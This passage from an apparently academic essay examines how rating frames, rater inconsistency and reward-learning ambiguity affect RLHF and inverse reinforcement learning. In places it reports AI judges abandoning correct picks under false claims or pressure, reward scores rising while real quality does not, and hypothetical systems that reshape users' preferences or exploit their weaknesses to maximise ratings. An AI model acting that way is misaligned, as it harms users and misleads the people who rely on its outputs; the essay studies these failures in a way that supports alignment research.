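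A waiter could test this by bringing both cakes to the table and asking her to choose. If she takes the apple cake whichever plate he puts down first, the analyst has good evidence that she prefers it and that the menu had stopped her from comparing the two. If she takes whichever cake arrives first, her choice gives the analyst no more reason to rank them than the menus did.

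## Human ratings of chatbot answers: frames in the data that train AI systems

Chatbot developers also have to decide which frames to trust, because they train their systems on people's judgments of answers. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public data set. When a user asked who the South African president was, one language model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from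 its earlier behavior.

The standard formula for fitting the scores is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If raters pick A three times out of four, the best-fitting score for A is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If they pick each answer half the time, the scores are equal.

A reward model scores every answer, so it can't leave a pair unranked as P* can. Suppose all raters pick A under one frame and B under another. A developer who weights both frames equally will get a model that gives A and B the same score, as it would if raters couldn't tell them apart.

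### Frames in the rating task

A rater may score each answer alone or compare two side by side, in which case one has to come first. The developer may ask her which answer is more helpful or which she would rather receive. It could also ask her to pick the worse answer instead of the better one, or give her less time. The person who later uses the chatbot encounters none of these features, so they are frames and not parts of the answers.

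Researchers have studied some of these frames much less than others. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the wording of the question, using a game in which a vehicle collects coins on its way to a goal. People compared two short stretches of play, where one might earn more points and the other show better decisions. Changing only the question could move people toward judging by one of these standards, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.

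Most of the evidence on presentation order comes from AI systems that act as judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that such judges sometimes changed their pick when two texts swapped places, mostly when the texts were similarly difficult.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the difference between asking for the better answer and asking for the worse one. Ten reward models scored every possible one-token reply, usually a word or part of a word, to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and this pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. But the study changed the question to the chatbot, not the instructions to raters, so it doesn't show whether people asked to pick the worse of two answers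 would leave the same one they would pick as better.

There is even less evidence for time pressure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name it as a cause of snap judgments but do not test it.

### Scoring and comparing the same answers

The most studied difference is between scoring answers and comparing them. In an early study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had online workers judge 500 pairs of chatbot answers in both formats. One group of 13 workers scored each answer from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the two answers in each pair. The researchers counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner.

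The two formats produced the same result on only 41 percent of pairs. In another 45 percent, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in the remaining 14 percent, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Even these reversals may have little to do with the format. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, and workers who compared the same pairs agreed with the majority of their colleagues only about 63 percent of the time. People may also change their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same answer 68 percent of the time. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. To isolate the effect of the format, an experiment would need the same people to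 use both formats and to repeat each one.

The format also affected which chatbot looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. Human judges compared the picks with answers from a reference system. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45 percent of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39 percent, and randomly chosen answers 34 percent. When people scored the answers instead, the two models' gains were nearly equal, at 4 to 5 percentage points. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore be too quick to conclude that the format was the right one.

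More recent studies often compare the formats to see which is better, and their results differ. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge legal documents written by an AI system. The researchers had told the system to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version for each of 30 tasks. When the lawyers compared versions, they preferred the one meant to be better 67 percent of the time. When they scored documents against a detailed list of criteria, that version was rated higher 54 percent of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long.

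But the better versions were usually longer. After collecting 300 more comparisons in which the worse version was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, comparisons would be about 56 percent accurate, hardly better than scores. Removing that effect may be wrong, though, since a good legal analysis often needs the extra length.

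Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found an advantage in scoring answers over comparing them. They took answers that AI judges had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the altered answer in about 35 percent of comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when they scored each answer separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges gave two answers almost the same score but still picked a winner when they had to compare them, and they often picked a different one when asked again. Comparing answers seems to make the differences between them easier to see, including differences that don't matter.

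Scores and rankings agree to some extent. In *EuroExec* (2026), the same evaluators scored and ranked answers to business questions, and the two rankings were positively related. But people differ in how often they give extreme scores, a problem that comparisons avoid. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some people gave the highest or lowest possible score 10 percent of the time and others 81 percent.

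Yang and colleagues point out that each format in effect defines quality, so neither can be the standard for judging the other. They used their own instructions to the AI system as the standard, while Tripathi and colleagues decided in advance that tone was irrelevant. Such decisions can be sensible, but they come from the researchers, not from the raters' choices.

### Raters who contradict themselves

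Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions within one person's ratings. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. A program found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, the figure was 55 percent.

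The PluriHarms figure exaggerates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought the two requests in four of those pairs should be rated differently, for instance because one asked for a more graphic story. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

Differences this large don't always mean that wording pushed people in one direction. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app had average ratings of 48 and 49, though 22 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences canceled out, as random errors would. Two requests for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor averaged 80 and 65, which looks more like a framing effect. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent,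 and a rater might reasonably see these two requests as different dangers, since one involved ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded items. For example, one version of a question asked how much participants liked an answer, and another asked how much they preferred it. For two reworded pairs of requests from PluriHarms, average harm ratings shifted by 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Two of the 15 participants (about 13 percent) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The sample was small, and two pairs of requests show little about wording in general.

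In their most striking result, they report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests, and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures need qualifying. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that.

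The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the 18.6 percent includes both groups of flips, excluding only the less consistent half flips about 11 percent of verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency behind these results is also questionable. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm the top rating is perfectly consistent, while someone who rates a plea for help differently from a request for instructions is less consistent. The more permissive raters might not contradict themselves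 if they saw the same request in two frames.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types, which they think developers should treat differently. They applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to identical answers from the same chatbot.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A friendly greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
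| Constructed preference: she forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the task and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: something went wrong with the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: she has a real attitude, though it may not be settled | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

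Measurement artifacts are the easiest to exclude. A rater who gives 91 to a reply that only repeats the question has probably misread it, which would be a characterization failure in Bernheim's sense. But an analyst who follows Bernheim would keep both scores when preferences are constructed, as with the reply about Kanye West, which can seem either balanced or evasive.

It is harder to tell when a rater has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference the scores might express. But a user might enjoy a cheerful greeting one day and find it irritating another. The researchers acknowledge that their classification involves interpretation. They also studied only inconsistent scores, so the table doesn't show how common each type is among all ratings.

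### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their stated preferences. Fifty online participants each saw 20 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. For ten of these choices, a new page then displayed one answer as the participant's choice and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the ten cases, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

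Participants noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised this answer for being specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people will often defend an answer they rejected, at least when they can no longer see the alternative. This is not a choice reversal, because each participant chose only once and an ordinary data set would have recorded that choice correctly. Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine who raised no objection during the task later described the trick in a questionnaire.

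The result is a bigger problem for remedies that ask raters to explain or confirm their choices. If a rater can justify either answer, her explanation is poor evidence that she thought carefully about the choice, and a developer can't use it to decide which of two conflicting choices to keep.

Wu then tried a similar trick on 15 AI judges. After a model had picked an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. Many of the models seem to have relied on their written reasons. When they had stated only a choice, four accepted the claim much more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent.

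Open pressure worked far better than deception. When Wu told the model that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to persuade.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained two small reward models on a public set of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took about 33 percent. But the usual test of a reward model, how often it predicts the answer people preferred, showed little of this damage. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

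The formula for fitting scores helps explain this. Suppose 95 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a score gap of ln 19, or 2.94. If one sixth of the labels are reversed, 80 percent still favor A, and the gap falls to ln 4, or 1.39. The gap has more than halved, but A still ranks first, so a test that checks only the order would not detect the change.

With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about which answer is better. Using a model trained on these data to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

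Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing those on the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is worrying because conflicts between frames seem to be concentrated among close pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that answers' scores were closer together when the two formats disagreed about them, and the order effects in *Pair Difficulty Matters* followed a similar pattern.

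An adviser who wrongly ranks two almost equally good desserts does little harm. But a reward model learns from each pair how to score new answers, so errors on close pairs can affect those scores too. However, Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas a frame would probably reverse only some.

### Remedies as choices of domain

Developers commonly deal with conflicting judgments by collecting all judgments in one format, pooling several formats or dropping inconsistent raters. Each method implies a view about which choice situations belong in the welfare-relevant domain, though developers rarely describe it that way.

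Suppose ten people judge three answers to a medical question, one short, one detailed and one evasive. Each person first scores the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and later compares them in pairs.

| Number of raters | Scores for short, detailed, evasive | Order when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 4, 2 | Short, detailed, evasive |
| 1 | 4, 6, 2 | Detailed, short, evasive |
| 6 | 6, 5, 2 | Detailed, short, evasive |

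Everyone puts the evasive answer last, so the remedies differ only on the other two. In the next table, a higher score counts as a vote for the answer that received it. The table also shows the reward gap that the formula would fit to these votes.

| Remedy | Votes for the short answer | Reward gap, short minus detailed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use scores only | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | Short is better |
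| Use comparisons only | 3 of 10 | −0.85 | Detailed is better |
| Pool both formats equally | 12 of 20 | 0.41 | Short is slightly better |
| Pool, with three times as many comparisons | 18 of 40 | −0.20 | Detailed is slightly better |
| Drop the six inconsistent raters | 6 of 8 | 1.10 | Short is better |
| Apply P* to each rater | – | – | Short for three raters, detailed for one, unranked for six |

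A developer who uses a single format will never see the conflict. The data look orderly because they were all collected under one frame, and the other frame might have given the opposite result. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is a good practical reason to collect comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparisons are a better guide than scores.

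Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training raters, or wording questions, so that the responses fit the learning algorithm's assumptions about how people choose. They think this changes how people express their preferences without changing what they want. It could make the data more useful to the algorithm, but people may not judge well in a frame that suits the algorithm.

Pooling counts both frames and averages over their disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, because someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can learn from. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes and how often. In the example, the result changes when the developer collects more comparisons, even though nobody's judgment has. Bernheim and Rangel's preponderance criterion, which follows the choice a person makes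 most often, has the same weakness.

Dropping inconsistent raters excludes people to resolve a disagreement between frames. With equal numbers of scores and comparisons, these raters split evenly between the two answers, so dropping them can't change which one wins the pooled vote, but it makes the preference look stronger. In the example, the gap grows from 0.41 to 1.10 because the developer has dropped six out of ten raters. This also removes their shared view that the evasive answer is worst, which they held under both formats.

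The raters who remain after filtering may want different things from those removed, just as the consistent choosers in Goldin and Reck's pension data were probably keener to enroll than the rest. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters saw more harm, so a chatbot trained only on their ratings would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Filtering may therefore not exclude any recognizable social group, but it still favors raters who see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it produces better reward models.

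P* uses the choices of all ten raters in both formats. It ranks the evasive answer last for everyone, so the developer can train the chatbot to avoid it. For six of the raters, it doesn't rank the other two answers against each other.

To justify excluding either the scores or the comparisons, the developer would need evidence about why they disagree. Perhaps the short answer leaves out a warning, and raters notice only when they see the detailed answer next to it. The comparisons would then be better informed, and the developer could exclude the scores. Or perhaps raters pick the detailed answer because it looks thorough, and a quiz shows that they haven't read it. That would be a reason to exclude the comparisons.

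Another possible reason to favor scores is that they are more realistic, since users normally see one answer at a time. But a user who never learns about the missing warning could be satisfied with the short answer and still be worse off.

Most data sets can't support this kind of analysis, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a project with a $5,000 budget. Repeats in the same format would show how often raters change their minds anyway. To measure the effect of the format, the developer would also need some raters to judge the same answers in both formats.

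## Learning a reward from a single frame: what a privileged frame would leave open

Suppose raters, developers and users agreed that one way of collecting judgments had authority over all others, perhaps a side-by-side comparison made without a time limit by someone who has read both answers carefully. Only choices made in this privileged frame would count, so the conflicts between frames would disappear.

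A system could then use those choices to learn a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and try to bring about outcomes with high scores. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for learning reward functions from choices. Computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use, researchers estimated travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But in both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and a privileged frame does not remove this problem.

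### Different rewards, same choices

Some differences between reward functions are trivial. If a café customer's reward is 3 for apple cake, 2 for cheesecake and 0 for fruit salad, multiplying every number by ten or adding five to each doesn't change which dessert is best. The standard formula for rating data depends only on the gap between two scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore notes that the best-fitting reward is unique only if the developer knows the reward of one reference action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that picks one reward from all those that fit. This constraint is a convention, like measuring altitude from sea level, and provides no evidence about what the person wants.

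Differences in the size of the gaps between rewards matter more. Suppose the customer always picks apple cake over cheesecake and cheesecake over fruit salad. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The café then offers her either a cheesecake or a coin toss between the other two desserts. The coin toss is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so she should take the cheesecake under the first set and the coin toss under the second.

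*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards remain hidden even with unlimited data. It shows that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. If the customer picks cheesecake over fruit salad only 90 percent of the time, the standard formula converts that figure into a gap between the two desserts' scores. This works only if her errors follow the formula.

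A less obvious ambiguity arises when people make several choices in a row. A woman walks to work through either the park or the market. Each route has two stages, and rewards in the second stage are multiplied by 0.9 because they come later. The table shows two reward functions that fit her behavior equally well.

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | 11 |
| Park to office | 10 | 0 |
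| Home to market | 5 | 5 |
| Market to office | 5 | 5 |
| Whole route through the park | 11 | 11 |
| Whole route through the market | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the first reward is correct, she mainly enjoys the walk from the park to the office. If the second is correct, she enjoys only getting to the park.

The second reward is a potential-shaped version of the first. Potential shaping gives each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

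R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. In the example, the park has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0. Entering the park adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 10 one stage later, which is worth 9 at the start of the walk. The two changes cancel, so neither route becomes better or worse. If home also had a potential, every route from home would lose the same amount.

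As Skalse and colleagues note, potential shaping never changes the best course of action in any environment. A system that learned the second reward would therefore do no harm if it had the right shaped reward for every possible step, but the data may not cover every step. Suppose the far gate of the park is locked one day, so that anyone who enters has to stay there, and staying is worth nothing to her. Under the first reward, the park is now worth 2 and the market 9.5, so she should go through the market. The complete shaped reward leads to the same choice, because it includes a penalty of 1 for each further period in the park. Discounted, these penalties add up to 9 and reduce the park's value from 11 to 2. But nobody has ever observed her staying in the park, so the penalty can't be inferred from the data, and a system that assumes it is zero will send her into the park.

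A learned reward can also fail in a new environment because the chances of different outcomes have changed. Suppose a man lives in a town where it rains on half of all days, and he never takes an umbrella. Taking one would be worth 0 to him. Two rewards for going without it fit his behavior:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average with rain on 50% of days | Average with rain on 90% of days |
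|---|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes getting wet | −4 | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| He likes getting wet | 6 | −4 | 1 | 5 |

If he moves to a town where it rains on 90 percent of days, the first reward implies that he should start taking an umbrella and the second that he should not. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of an outcome differ between the old and new environments, the old data are compatible with any average reward in the new one. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out. If they depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

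Observing people in several environments helps, since the man's behavior in the rainy town would soon show which reward was right. But the problem is harder when people don't discount the future at a constant rate, as with present bias. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that such a person's behavior generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the best course of action for them.

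People may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner and assumes only that her results approach the best available ones over time. In general, we can then infer only her preferred action in each situation. If the café customer learns this way, the café can find out that she likes apple cake best, but not what to bring her when it has sold out.

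### Goals and competence

An analyst who tries to infer a reward usually starts with a model of how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases and errors. Without a model that restricts the planner, every reward is compatible with every pattern of behavior.

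Suppose a woman always picks soup over salad. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | She takes the dish she wants more | Soup |
| Salad | She takes the dish she wants less | Soup |
| Neither | She takes soup out of habit | Soup |

Offering her more dishes doesn't help. If she also picks soup over stew and stew over salad, an analyst can reverse the ranking, assume she always takes what she wants least, and again predict every choice.

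The second explanation is about as simple as the first, so it can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first explanation into the second means reversing the reward and then reversing the planner so that it seeks low rewards. This adds only a few symbols, however long the first program was.

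A preference for simplicity can also favor the wrong explanations. The shortest explanations add almost nothing to a description of what the person does. One is that she acts purely out of habit, and another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation is longer because it needs more detail. For the MIT students whose offers followed their social security numbers, it would have to include how far the number moved each student's offer and what the student would have offered otherwise.

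Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation takes a single symbol, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

Without some further assumption, no system can serve the woman reliably. A system that always brings soup is always wrong if she wants salad. Tossing a coin makes it wrong half the time whichever she wants, and no other policy has a better worst case.

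Asking her doesn't settle the matter on its own, because saying "I like soup" is also behavior, and someone who reliably chose the wrong dish might also reliably say the wrong thing. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people usually mean what they say and choose things they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give an example in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*: we assume that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

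Bernheim's presumption in favor of consistent choices is an assumption of this kind. It is enough to dismiss the idea that the woman secretly wants salad, and few people would object.

The argument is more troubling when both explanations are plausible. The low-paid young employees who declined a pension may have needed the money, or they may have been unable to resist spending it. In either case they would decline, even on a perfectly designed form.

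### Inattention and distorted experience

Recent work finds the same difficulty with more ordinary kinds of error. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater who compares two answers with limited attention. The log-odds that she picks the first answer are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value she would see if she considered everything relevant, β is the attention she pays, and η is any pull toward one answer for other reasons, such as its position. If 62 percent of raters pick the first answer, the log-odds are 0.5. The answers may differ by 0.5 and get full attention (β = 1), or they may differ by 5 and get very little (β = 0.1). They may also be equally good, with a pull of 0.5 toward the first. Collecting more ratings would only measure the 62 percent more precisely.

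Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The standard formula treats both as small differences in reward, even though the hidden difference could be a dangerous error in a fluent answer.

Uneven attention can even make the fitted scores rank answers in the wrong order. In an example based on Xing's, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. So 88 percent prefer B to C, while only 60 percent prefer A to B, and 60 percent prefer A to C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but if developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C much more often than A does.

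If a single score for each answer fully explained the ratings, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C. In the example, the first two leads add up to log-odds of 2.4, but the third is only 0.4. Xing looked for mismatches like this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The mismatches made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds between models, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where only chance caused them. The excess is statistically significant but small. It might have nothing to do with attention, because the votes combine different questions and voters.

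*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose a woman chooses repeatedly between two restaurants, which serve good meals 80 and 40 percent of the time. She mistakes half of the bad meals for good ones, so the meals seem good to her 90 and 70 percent of the time. If she learns from experience in the usual way, her visits will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose restaurants really do serve good meals that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone who sees only which restaurant she visits can't do better than guess whether she is biased.

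An observer may learn more by intervening, for example by having one restaurant serve a long run of bad meals. An unbiased diner would give up on the restaurant, but a diner with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, might keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can detect such bias if the diner is confident enough in the restaurant beforehand. But it can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on her beliefs. If she overlooks some good meals but always recognizes bad ones, she will respond to the bad run just as an unbiased diner would.

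### Options the frame never offers

A frame that suits careful judgment may cover only a few options. An employee who can only accept or decline a pension doesn't reveal whether she would rather contribute 3 or 6 percent of her salary. It can also be unclear which options a person knew about. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* acknowledges that its model for learning from people's demonstrations assumes complete information about the available choices. If an employee never noticed the 6 percent option, her choice of 3 percent is no evidence that she likes 6 percent less.

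A reward model fills such gaps by extrapolating from features that options share. Suppose that in every pair of answers the raters see, the longer answer is also the more accurate one, by the same number of points. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then predict the same ratings, and so does any mixture of the two. But they score a long, inaccurate answer differently, and the raters never saw one. Developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so it may produce many answers like this.

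The gap can be large. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a system moves to an environment where the situations are very different, its learned reward will depend mostly on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate.

Extrapolation can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences while taxes on new cars were high. The researchers then predicted the effects of lower taxes, which Danes had hardly experienced. They found that lower taxes on new cars, combined with a higher gas tax, could make most citizens better off. Economists want a reward function to answer questions like this. But the answer depends on the researchers' model of car buyers as well as on the observed choices.

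### Why this frame has authority

As with the café's two menus, choices made in a privileged frame don't show that the frame deserves its authority. Asking the person which frame to trust would lead to the regress of meta-choices. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, apply a similar argument to behavioral welfare economics. Economists exclude choices made under ancillary conditions such as addiction, but a list of preferences isn't enough to determine which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information. Edelman and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on judgments about human flourishing and authenticity that come from outside the preferences.

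They are right that some outside judgment is necessary, but some judgments are much easier to accept than others. Few people would dispute Bernheim's premise that a choice based on a misunderstanding is a poor guide to welfare, but many more would dispute the premise that a plan made on Sunday is wiser than a choice made on Tuesday.

### When the system creates the frame

A deployed AI system also decides what to show people, in what order and with what default, so it creates frames itself. It may also change what people want.

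*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and rates it at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because the total is positive by the third exposure.

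Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure of a case like Bob's may not show which preferences should count. Using the preferences he started with as the privileged frame seems like a good solution here, but the same numbers could describe an exercise program that he hates at first and then enjoys. In that case, many people would rather trust his later preferences.

Even a fixed standard can lead a system to influence people in ways they come to regret. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that privileges this ambition will push him to become a poet. He will then dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step, but the system will keep encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

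Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious goals resembles P*. It allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the system can never do anything. The comparison assumes that the system already knows all these possible preferences, so better methods for learning them would not solve the problem.

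Influence can also affect choices made within the privileged frame. Every month, a developer might ask users the same carefully worded question about what they want to see. Their answers may still change if the system has spent the month showing them conspiracy theories.

A system that models people's weaknesses can exploit them without changing people's preferences. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Some features of a video, such as its storyline, give users something they value. Others, such as cliffhangers, only exploit their weaknesses. A system with an accurate model of how users responded to both got them to finish about 77 percent of its videos, compared with 46 percent for one that always picked the video they would value most. But on a scale where spending the time on something else is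 worth 0, the first system's users ended up at about −2.4 and the second's at about +3. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't measure how much harm real recommenders do, but they illustrate how a system could predict choices very well and still leave people worse off.

### What a privileged frame can achieve

A privileged frame works best for a narrow task. When a waiter brings two cakes and asks a customer to choose, he doesn't need to know her whole reward function, because every reward that fits her choice ranks the same cake first. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to find the best course of action. The main exception is data from perfectly consistent comparisons when outcomes are uncertain, as with the coin toss between desserts. The result assumes that the system has the right model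 of how people choose. For a task like this, conflict between frames is a bigger problem than an ambiguous reward, because two conflicting frames lead to different cakes.

Evidence of misunderstanding can justify a privileged frame for such a task, as with the woman who misread the compound-interest description. But this reason applies only to that misunderstanding, so it can't settle a conflict between two frames she understands equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity and errors in the model of the person will realistically never disappear, except possibly in very narrow domains. This is another reason to limit privileged frames to particular tasks.

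An analyst who gives one frame authority can still use choices made in other frames to help explain the ones that count, as Goldin and Reck did by comparing two pension defaults. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each source rules out some rewards that the other does not.

A developer who privileges comparisons could therefore still collect some scores. If a rater's comparisons and scores disagree, the comparisons would decide which answer the chatbot learns to prefer. But the disagreement might help the developer discover that the rater had missed an error in one answer.

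### Judging preferences by people's own standards

Developers might also justify a frame by appealing to the standards people use to judge their own preferences. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that some people may think moral values matter more than tastes, or that their unconscious prejudices should not count. These standards could help a system resolve conflicts between a person's preferences.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's values together with the reasons behind them, in what they call thick models of value. A person may put her career ahead of her relationships because she is ambitious or because others expect it of her. Her choices may be the same either way, but a thick model would distinguish the two cases. They would also represent one value as an improvement on another, for example because it accounts for something the other left out.

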